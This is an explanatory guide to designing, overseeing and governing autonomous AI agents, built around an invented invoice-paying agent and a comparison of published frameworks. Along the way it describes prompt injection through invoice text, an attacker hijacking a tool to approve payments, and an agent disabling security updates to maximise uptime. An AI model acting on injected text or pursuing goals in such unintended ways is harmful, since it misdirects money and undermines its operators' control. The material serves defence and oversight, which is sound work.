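# Operational design guidance for builders and operators of autonomous AI systems

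## What is operational design guidance, and who needs it?

Operational design guidance is practical advice for people who build or run autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each one. It covers what to specify before the system starts work, which limits to set, what to test, what to monitor while the system runs and what to do when it fails. These systems include physical machines, such as driverless vehicles and warehouse robots, and software, such as agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) connected to software tools, data and accounts, so that its output can change a database, send an email or move money.

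People often confuse guidance with several other kinds of text about the same systems. One is a *principle*, a general statement of value with no test or threshold attached. An engineer can fully agree with the principle that humans should stay in control of what an AI system does with money and still not know which payments need a signature.

A *law* imposes duties that hold whether or not an organisation has read any advice on how to meet them. In Singapore, for example, organisations don't have to follow the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guidance document from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). But they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

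A *standard* is a set of requirements agreed by a recognised body and worded precisely enough for an assessor to check. The European standards body ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and allows "must" only in quotations. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an organisation that relies on human oversight to reduce a risk shall design, verify and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. An assessor can check whether these measures exist, but the requirement leaves open which actions a person should see.

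*Guidance* deals with that remaining question. IMDA suggests an approval step before high-stakes actions or irreversible ones, such as payments. It advises that the request to the human approver be short, free of raw logs and clear about the risk. A *procedure* is what one organisation has decided to do. For example, at nine on Monday the accounts clerk opens the queue of held payments, calls any supplier whose bank details have changed, using the number already on file, and releases or rejects each payment by noon. If she is away, her deputy does it.

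A document's title and headings are a poor clue to what kind of document it is. ETSI, for example, groups its requirements under thirteen headings and calls each one a principle. It is more useful to ask whether two people checking the same system against the text would reach the same answer.

### An invoice-paying agent

An invented example, with hypothetical figures, will make the practices easier to follow. A company receives supplier invoices by e-mail. Its agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order in the purchasing system and schedules a payment. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a week, averaging €500, over 40 working hours. That is €1 million a week, or €25,000 an hour, with a new invoice every 72 seconds.

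The task is appealing to automate partly because it is dull, but automating it carries risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in May 2026, describes a scenario involving a very similar agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every action. The scenario is hypothetical, but nothing in it requires exotic technology.

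### What changes when a system acts

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system broadly. The system's outputs may be content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they "can influence physical or virtual environments" (quoted from the European Commission's *Article 3* page). The definition therefore covers both a chatbot and the invoice agent, although they are quite different things to a designer.

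When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, somebody usually reads it before anything happens. That reader is a safeguard, a technical or organisational measure that prevents a harmful action or limits its effect, even if nobody planned it that way. The invoice agent has no such reader. If it starts misreading a currency at ten in the morning and a clerk notices at two, it has already processed 200 invoices and scheduled about €100,000 in payments. IMDA warns that the speed of agents makes it hard for oversight to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm. A human could approve every action, but IMDA expects constant approval to produce alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine that has performed well so far.

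An error in one step can also cause errors in later ones. IMDA gives the example of a stock-control agent whose model makes up an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Even independent errors add up across steps. If the invoice agent takes five steps per invoice, gets each right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, then 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 of invoices have no mistakes. About 98 a week contain at least one mistake, compared with 20 if there were a single step. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, for instance when a misread amount matches no order, or it may make the problem worse. If the agent stores a wrong bank account number for a supplier, every later invoice from that supplier is affected. The stored number is then a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm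 under foreseeable conditions, and it can remain there for weeks before any money goes to the wrong account.

Finally, some actions are hard to undo. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it, but it can't take back an e-mail sent to an outside party. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of what it sets off, such as a contract or a sale. In the invoice example, the company can withdraw a scheduled payment until the bank executes it. After that, it has to ask the recipient for the money back, and a fraudster won't return it. The delay between scheduling and execution gives the company valuable time to stop the payment, but a designer in a hurry could easily remove it.

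Most established practice for automated software carries over to agents, and the new work lies mainly where the system interprets language or chooses its own next step. Companies have run automatic payments for decades with nobody reading each one. IMDA calls the risks of agents familiar, since agents are software and inherit its weaknesses, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber-security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. But an ordinary payment program applies fixed rules, and a tester can work through the cases. The agencies point out that an agent may take different actions on identical prompts, because the model's output and the surrounding context vary. An agent is also open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.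 A conventional program would not act on a sentence in an invoice asking the reader to update the bank details, but an agent might.

### The parts of an agent and the loop of a machine

Processing an invoice shows how the parts fit together. The invoice arrives by e-mail, and software around the *model* passes the text to it along with *instructions*, the plain-language rules that set out the agent's role. The model can only produce text, so to search a database or pay a supplier it writes a request to use a *tool*, such as "search the purchase orders for this number". The surrounding software checks the request against the agent's *permissions*, runs the search if they allow it and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it requests a payment. It also uses *data*, here the invoices, the orders and the list of suppliers, and perhaps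 *memory*, information kept from earlier work, such as the fact that one supplier always bills in two parts.

IMDA's list of components also includes planning, the protocols by which agents communicate with tools and each other, controls such as human approvals, and logging. From these it derives a distinction that designers will often need. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The two can vary independently. An invoice agent that works out its own steps but can pay only known suppliers, and never more than €1,000, has a small action-space and high autonomy. One that can pay anyone any amount, provided a clerk confirms each step, has a large action-space and low autonomy. The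 first agent's limits hold even if the model goes badly wrong, because the payment tool will refuse any request that exceeds them, whereas the safeguard on the second depends on how carefully the clerk checks each step.

A physical system works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) describes an agent that looks after industrial equipment. Sensors report unusual vibration and heat, and the agent compares the readings with manuals and past failures. If the likely damage exceeds a set threshold, it halts the machine at once and reports afterwards. It needs a manager's approval to restart the machine. The design has a fast loop close to the equipment for reflexes and a slower central one for diagnosis, because a failing motor can break before a long analysis is finished. Park worked through the case only on paper, so it explains the loop but doesn't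 show that such an agent would perform well.

Checking the result of an action is the step most easily left out. In Park's case, after the agent sends the stop command, a sensor has to confirm that the rotation speed is zero before the agent treats the machine as stopped. Park describes skipping this check as assuming that "execution equals success". It is easy to make the same assumption with software. When the bank's system accepts the invoice agent's request, this shows only that the request was well formed. Someone or something still has to check that the right supplier received the right sum.

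### Builders, operators and everyone else

The *builder* is whoever designs, develops or assembles the system. For the invoice agent this might be a software firm that combines a bought-in language model with its own payment tools. Firms that make the parts are component suppliers, and they count as builders too. IMDA separates model developers, platform providers, tooling providers and the system providers who put the whole together. (The trading firms that send the invoices are suppliers only in the everyday sense, and have no part in building anything.)

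The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the system and runs it day to day, here the company that pays the invoices. *Users* are the people who work with the system, such as the accounts clerks. An *affected outsider* bears the consequences of the system without building, running or using it, like a small supplier that cannot pay wages because the agent wrongly rejected its invoice. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that writes and runs its own agent is both builder and operator.

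These terms have different meanings in different documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, "operator" in the AI Act covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so a firm that only builds a system can be an operator in EU law. The company in the example would be a deployer, though ETSI notes that an organisation in that position can also become a provider if it changes the system. ETSI also includes the role of data custodian, who controls permissions on data and its integrity. In the example this is whoever maintains the list of suppliers' bank accounts. If that list were corrupted, even an agent with perfect judgement would pay the wrong people. ETSI's definition of "affected entities" is less helpful. It covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output,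 which, taken literally, leaves out the supplier with the unpaid bill.

### Decisions from purpose to retirement

Guidance has to reach each of these people while they still have a choice to make. The table lists the main decisions over a system's life. "Operational design domain" means the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work safely.

| Stage | Decision | Question for the invoice agent |
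|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the task suit an agent, and what counts as success? | Would fixed matching rules do the job? |
| Design | What are the operational design domain, the access and the approval points? | Which suppliers, currencies and amounts may it handle? |
| Development | Which parts come from outside, and what hazards does the whole present? | Who vets the tool that extracts text from invoices? |
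| Release | What evidence justifies live use, and on what scale? | How well must it match past invoices first? |
| Operation | What do people watch, and who can stop the system? | Who hears about a changed bank account? |
| Change | Which changes call for new tests and approval? | Does a new model version count as a new system? |
| Retirement | What does the operator shut off, keep and delete? | Who closes its mailbox and bank access? |

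The first row alone can settle the matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, rules out the invoice agent. IMDA is more permissive. It agrees that fixed workflows serve some tasks better, but its ordinary levels of human involvement include an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A cautious company could follow much of both sets of advice by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person release them, though this would save less labour.

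The last row, retirement, gets less attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group their practices under design, development, deployment and operation, and have no stage for it. ETSI does have an end-of-life phase, which requires developers and operators who decommission a system to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. An agent's accounts matter at least as much as its data. If the company replaces its invoice agent and forgets to cancel the old one's credentials, they can still be used to schedule payments, with nobody watching. The central register of agent identities that IMDA suggests would help, provided someone is responsible for removing retired agents from it.

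## Why are ethics principles not enough?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why ethics principles leave many practical decisions open. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. One review found that many had converged on principles much like the classic four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

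Doctors have worked with such principles for decades, but Mittelstadt argues that the principles work in medicine because of the supports around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports. Aviation helps show which of the four matter most, because it made a dangerous technology very safe without having patients or a Hippocratic oath.

### Four things medicine has

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health, and professional codes and regulation back this with a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to put the client's interests first. A private firm that builds AI owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI development are competitive rather than cooperative, as they are in medicine. The invoice agent's builder wants sales, the company running the agent wants lower costs, and the suppliers want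 prompt payment.

Aviation suggests that a field can manage without this support. Aircraft makers also work for shareholders, but a regulator won't let a new airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that the plane is safe. Mittelstadt similarly concedes that hospitals face commercial pressure and that strict regulation keeps it in check. Regulation can fail, though. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

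Medicine also has a long professional history, and its norms often changed after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of what a good developer does. Aviation built its norms in about a century, largely by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards, so a young field can catch up. But crashes are hard to miss, whereas Mittelstadt points out that AI developers may never see the effects of a design choice. For example, the builder of the invoice agent may not find out that it keeps rejecting invoices with an unusual layout, even though the suppliers do. AI developers who want to learn from failures as aviation did will have to look for them.

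Medicine's third support, its tested methods for turning principles into practice, matters most for operational guidance. Ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies translate principles for clinical use, and clinicians rarely reason from the principles themselves. Mittelstadt finds no comparably proven methods in AI development. He adds that agreeing on a principle doesn't mean agreeing on the requirements people derive from it. Each step of the derivation involves a new choice that needs its own justification.

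Aviation shows how a broad safety goal can be turned into a design requirement. Regulators require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. If a control channel fails once in 100,000 hours, one channel is far from good enough. Two channels fail in the same hour with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target as long as the failures really are independent. The method works partly because everybody agrees on what counts as a crash. But Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what they require. The meaning of human control of payments is less settled than that of a crash, but less contested than that of fairness or dignity.

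Finally, medicine has ways to hold doctors to account. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. A software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working, because few countries require a licence. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Aviation regulators license individual pilots and maintenance engineers, but for design the European regulator approves the organisation and certifies the aircraft. That approach is closer to another of Mittelstadt's proposals, that AI ethics should deal with organisations as well as individual professionals. It also looks more practical for agents, which several firms often build together.

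Legislators have narrowed this last gap since 2019, most visibly with the EU's AI Act, but there is still "no legal demand to be ethical" (O’Hara, 2026, *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*). An organisation can meet every specific duty the law imposes while ignoring its own published principles.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

If ethics principles work by shaping developers' decisions, the effect should be observable. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested for this effect using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half of the participants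 (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, mostly based on real dilemmas that developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, for students or for professionals. The result did not change when they counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

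One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an official test. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 chose to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of 56 in the other group.

The experiment is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of 49 and 56 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and correcting for 11 scenarios raises that threshold, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the code. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague statement rather than with no statement. McNamara and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do at an imaginary firm with no enforcement.

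Enforcement seems to matter. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) which found that simply having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the software. This was a side result of the experiment, and these students may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result is at most a hint that a concrete case may influence a developer more than a general statement does. For the invoice agent, a one-page account of a real payment fraud might do more good than a list of values.

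### The charge of uselessness, and a reply

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes further than Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because people can define the key terms to suit themselves. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as contributing to sustainability. They are isolated because engineers train and work in places that largely ignore ethics. In one study he cites, participants from five companies all said that ethics was important but that their AI development took no account of it. They are toothless because nothing happens to a firm that breaks them. When Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles, the council was to have no power to veto a project.

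Munn concludes that ethics principles are a dangerous distraction because they use up money and attention that could go to more effective work. Part of his alternative is to focus more narrowly on accuracy, auditing and governance.

Munn's evidence doesn't fully support his criticism of ethics principles. He cites the ACM experiment as showing that developers did not change their established ways of working, but the experiment did not observe anyone at work. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) calls the criticism mostly unfair and misguided, and replies that various guidelines already contain what Munn proposes. The complaint that principles are toothless also seems to be more about missing enforcement than about the principles themselves. An organisation can attach consequences to a principle once it has made the principle specific enough for someone to breach.

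Another problem with replacing principles with audits is that an auditor needs to know what the system is for. Suppose the company could set its agent either to pay every supplier within a week or to hold each payment until the last legal day to keep the cash longer. Both versions could match every invoice correctly and pass the same audit, but small suppliers would much prefer the first. To choose between them, the company has to decide what it owes the people it pays, and it can't settle that by measuring accuracy.

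Trade-offs raise the same difficulty. Suppose a strict fraud filter catches both fraudulent invoices in a typical week but delays 100 honest ones, while a looser filter catches one and delays ten. A test that measures these results can't determine how many delays to honest suppliers are acceptable to prevent one fraud.

Safety engineering, which supplies many of the practices in operational guidance, also involves ethical judgements. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) describes ethical factors in design that include the transfer of risk, the trade-off between capability and risk, and the British test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Principles also bear on whether to build a system at all, a question most checklists skip because they assume that decision has been made.

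### Methods for getting from a principle to a requirement

Defence organisations have worked on this problem more than most, because mistakes in their field can kill people. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) reviews three attempts. The US Department of Defense assigns lines of work to named offices. Its Defense Innovation Unit gives project teams questions for each phase, such as whether they have clearly defined their tasks. Australia's defence science agency adds a risk matrix in which the team records, for each activity, the ethical issue, the risk of leaving it unaddressed, the planned actions, a timeline and the person responsible.

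The matrix resembles an ordinary project risk register, so engineers would know how to use it. Blanchard and colleagues find a weakness in the work that comes before filling it in, since a team can answer "yes, we have defined our tasks" without any criterion for a good definition. The American guidance also leaves hard ethical choices to local staff who may have no training in making them.

*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for that earlier stage. An independent board would apply it, with members including technical, legal and ethical experts and representatives of the people the system affects. The board first divides the system's life into steps, from procurement to retirement, and identifies the ethical risks and the accountable people at each. The steps need to be narrow enough that the board doesn't overlook risks, but not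 so fine that the guidance becomes unwieldy.

Next, the board interprets each principle by its purpose, much as a court interprets a constitution. It asks which values or rights the principle protects, and then what somebody must do at each step to protect them. For instance, a board might interpret the UK Ministry of Defence's principle of human-centricity as requiring every project to have an analysis of its ethical risks and an effective plan for reducing them before it leaves procurement.

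The last step is balancing. When two principles conflict, the board states the conditions under which one takes precedence, and how strictly a project must meet each requirement. It might tolerate some lack of transparency from a supplier of logistics software, but far less from a supplier of combat systems.

The method makes value judgements visible before an engineer buries them in a setting. But Taddeo and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical requirements, which were not produced by a board of the kind they describe. The method is also expensive. A company automating its invoices won't convene experts in international law, though it could ask an accounts clerk, a supplier and someone from outside the project to spend an afternoon on the same three steps.

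### "Humans stay in control", worked through

The table applies this approach to the invoice agent, with hypothetical figures throughout.

| Stage | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Principle | Humans stay in control. |
| Question | Does a person check the riskiest payments, and can a person stop any other payment before the money is hard to recover? |
| Requirement | The payment tool shall hold a payment until an accounts clerk approves it if it takes the supplier's total for the week above €5,000, or if the supplier's bank details changed in the past 30 days. It shall wait 24 hours before sending any other payment to the bank, and a clerk shall be able to cancel the payment in that time. |
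| Test | In a copy of the system with no real money, submit 200 invoices, 40 of which should trigger a hold. Some of the 40 complete a large bill split into small ones, and some contain text claiming that approval is unnecessary. The tool must hold all 40, and a clerk must succeed in cancelling ten of the others. |
| Record | For each held payment, the reason, what the clerk saw, the decision, the clerk's name and the time. Also every cancellation and every change to the limits. |
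| Owner | The head of accounts, listed by name, with a named deputy. She can suspend the agent, and nobody can change the limits without her approval. |

Turning the principle into a question takes the most judgment. "Control" could mean that a person approves every payment. At five minutes each, 2,000 payments would take about 167 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time clerks, and the company would have little reason to use an agent. "Control" could also mean only that managers set the rules and read a monthly report, but by then a fraudster would have spent the money. The principle's purpose helps to choose between these readings. The company wants to avoid losing money it can't recover, and it wants somebody to be able to answer for each payment. If the two conditions hold back 60 payments a week, checking them takes five hours.

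The requirement applies to the payment tool rather than to the language model's instructions because a tester can read a fixed rule in the tool as well as try it out. If the model instead decided each time whether to hold a payment, and the cases were independent, 40 successes out of 40 tests would still be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a failure rate of about 7%.

The limit in the requirement also needs to be weekly, because a limit on single payments would let a fraudster collect €12,000 in three invoices of €4,000.

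The finished requirement is much easier to check than the principle, but it covers less. Nobody reviews the other 1,940 payments each week in advance, so human control over them consists of a 24-hour period in which somebody might notice a problem. The company may find this acceptable, but the €5,000 figure doesn't follow from the principle, and someone can agree that humans should stay in control without agreeing to that figure. This is Mittelstadt's point about separate justification, and a good reason for the company to record why it chose the figure.

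The test also doesn't detect whether the clerk is paying attention. Someone who clicks "approve" 60 times without reading still meets the requirement and leaves a perfect record. (A later section covers how well human approval works in practice.) Blanchard and colleagues warn that an organisation which measures compliance only with numbers is likely to get superficial compliance, and they see a role for qualitative evidence as well. For example, the head of accounts could go through five approvals with the clerk each month and ask what she checked and what would have made her refuse. Her answers couldn't be scored as pass or fail, but they would reveal sooner than the log if she was approving without reading.

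The requirement also narrows "humans" to the company's own staff. It covers only outgoing payments, so it gives no control to a supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects. The company should therefore keep the principle in the same document as the requirement, so that a reviewer who hears from that supplier can cite it when asking for a second requirement, such as one that gives suppliers a person to call.

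## Which frameworks already give this guidance?

The company with the invoice agent could start from guidance that government agencies, standards bodies and language model developers have already published, instead of working out every requirement from a principle. This guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies, unlike the EU's AI Act. The newest documents deal with software agents. Builders of physical systems have their own safety standards, such as UL 4600 for self-driving vehicles.

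### The guidance from six cyber-security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance mainly covers agents built on large language models and is meant for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry. It has no legal force, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses suffered by anyone who relies on it.

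The agencies divide the risks into five classes. *Privilege* risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from an attacker stealing its credentials. *Design and configuration* risks come from how people set up the system, for instance if the software checks the agent's permissions only at start-up. *Behaviour* risks include an agent pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require a reboot. *Structural* risks arise from the links between agents, tools and data, through which a small error can spread. *Accountability* risks arise when nobody can work out which component or design choice caused an error, such as a wrong payment.

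These classes overlap. The agencies place their procurement scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and approves payments, under privilege. But the scenario also involves a compromised third-party component, which is a structural risk, and logs that look legitimate, which make it harder to hold anyone to account. The classes are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding risks than for sorting incidents afterwards.

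The advice lists more than 100 recommended practices under four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. Each stage begins with a note on its main readers, so a company that buys its agent can concentrate on the last two and use the first two to prepare questions for its supplier. Some practices are simple, like writing down what the agent must not do. Others need specialist staff, like making an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. The agencies don't rank the practices, so a company with one agent and two IT staff gets little help in deciding where to start.

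The agencies sensibly advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Existing tests of agent security may give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If an organisation can't test a safeguard properly, it makes sense to limit the damage the agent could do without it.

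But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and some of the practices they recommend make sense only for riskier work, such as having several agents and a human approve high-stakes actions. They also observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The restriction is probably best understood as a default for organisations starting now, and the stronger controls as guidance for those that give agents riskier work.

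### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister announced the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents. The framework is for organisations that build or buy agents, and it extends a general AI framework from 2020. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, incorporating feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June.

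The framework has four dimensions. An organisation first assesses the risks and limits them in advance, which includes deciding whether the task suits an agent. It makes people meaningfully accountable by allocating duties among its teams and suppliers and choosing which actions need approval. It applies technical controls and processes during development, testing and monitoring. Finally, it enables the people who use the agent to use it responsibly. IMDA expects organisations to revisit earlier decisions when monitoring reveals something unexpected.

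The last dimension covers a problem that security guidance tends to miss. If agents take over entry-level work, staff may lose the knowledge they need to do a critical process by hand when the agent fails. At the invoice company, for example, nobody in accounts might remember in two years how to match an invoice to an order. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the May version covers this risk in more detail and adds advice on choosing between types of control and on managing small changes that could have large effects.

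The May version also added case studies, fourteen of them from companies and public bodies, including the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google, Workday and Singapore's government technology agency. One of the most detailed is from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

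The case shows how a company can turn broad risk factors into a working rule, but its scoring may understate the risk of password resets. Dayos treats them as fully reversible and has a reviewer check a sample of the agent's automatic actions every two weeks. An engineer can reverse the reset itself, but if an impostor requested it, whatever they did with the account before the next review may be impossible to undo.

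IMDA also contributed its own case on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat applications. It advises organisations to avoid using OpenClaw out of the box in systems that handle financial transactions, to give it its own credentials, and to try forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold.

The framework's main gap is that it sets few thresholds. IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier, but the organisation has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In the January version, IMDA also acknowledged an unsolved problem with current identity management systems. They usually assume a single person with fixed permissions, so they work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents to help it.

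### NIST's framework, overlays and initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before most organisations had AI agents. The framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. It has four functions: *govern* (set policies and responsibilities), *map* (establish what the system is for and whom it could affect), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). The framework also covers safe decommissioning, a stage missing from the six agencies' guidance.

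The framework's generality makes it less useful to engineers. For instance, NIST asks organisations to have a way to deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended, and to assign responsibility for doing so. The invoice company still has to decide who can stop its agent, how quickly, and what happens to queued payments. A revision could add such detail for agents, but *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned web reference, listed no timetable for one in 2026.

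NIST's planned security overlays are likely to be much more specific. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use and many other organisations choose to. An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that whoever writes an overlay selects controls, modifies them, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. One control, for example, requires an organisation to choose a time limit and disable accounts within it once they no longer belong to a user. An overlay for agents could set that limit at one day (an invented figure). The company would then have to close its old invoice agent's accounts within a day of retiring it.

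NIST has no control overlay for AI agents yet. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, such as credit scoring, in January 2026. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, with no draft for either.

The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directed federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The proposed use cases still cover the same kinds of systems. NIST did not change its earlier documents, so anyone looking for its work on agents now needs to search under both names.

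NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a wider effort, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how to verify an agent's identity. The initiative began with consultation rather than requirements. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and comments on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April, and it invited organisations to register for sector-specific listening sessions.

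The initiative's guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the resulting standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice for software firms if, for example, a large bank buys only from those that meet it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a *management-system standard*, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work rather than for any one product. An organisation that adopts it must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify an organisation that meets the requirements,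 and a customer can require certification in a contract.

Suppose the invoice company had set its weekly limit for unapproved payments at €50,000 per supplier instead of €5,000. It could probably still get a certificate if it had assessed the risk, recorded who accepted it and reviewed the decision on schedule. The certificate would be good evidence that somebody was managing the risk, but weak evidence that the agent paid the right people. Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, because an organisation can have just one department or service certified.

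### Guides from model developers

The guides closest to an engineer's daily work come from model developers. In *Building effective agents* (2024), Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses them. It advises builders to start with the simplest arrangement that works. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can change data and whether its actions are reversible.

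These guides also contain lessons from building agents that a government agency would be unlikely to discover. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that start from the current folder) after it moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. This fix supports the earlier argument for putting limits in the tool rather than in the model's instructions.

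Developers' guides have also influenced official ones. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's parts partly from Anthropic's guide. These firms earn money when people use their models, so they have little reason to discourage that use. Anthropic's advice to prefer simpler arrangements is more credible because it goes against that interest. The guides are weakest on matters inside the operator's organisation, such as who is responsible for a wrong payment. They are not legally binding, although a developer's terms of use can bind its customers.

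### What each document covers

The table gives a rough judgement of coverage. "Much" means many specific measures for agents, "some" means a few, "general" means a call for a process with no measures specific to agents, and "little" means almost nothing. The table leaves out NIST's agent overlays, which have no draft, and NIST's standards initiative, which began with consultation.

| Practice | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Developers' guides |
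|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of operation | Some | Much | General | General | Some |
| Finding hazards | Much | Much | General | General | Little |
| Access | Much | Much | Little | Little | Some |
| Human approval | Much | Much | General | General | Some |
| Stopping and undoing | Much | Some | General | Little | Some |
| Evidence for release | Much | Much | General | General | Some |
| Monitoring and change | Much | Much | General | General | Little |
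| Incidents | Some | Some | General | General | Little |
| Division of duties | Some | Much | General | General | Little |
| Users' training and skills | Some | Much | General | General | Little |

Incident handling is the practice the frameworks cover least. The six agencies recommend writing and testing a response plan for a compromised agent, but operators would have to write most of it themselves. The agencies also refer readers to more specialised material for finding hazards, such as the list of agent threats from OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

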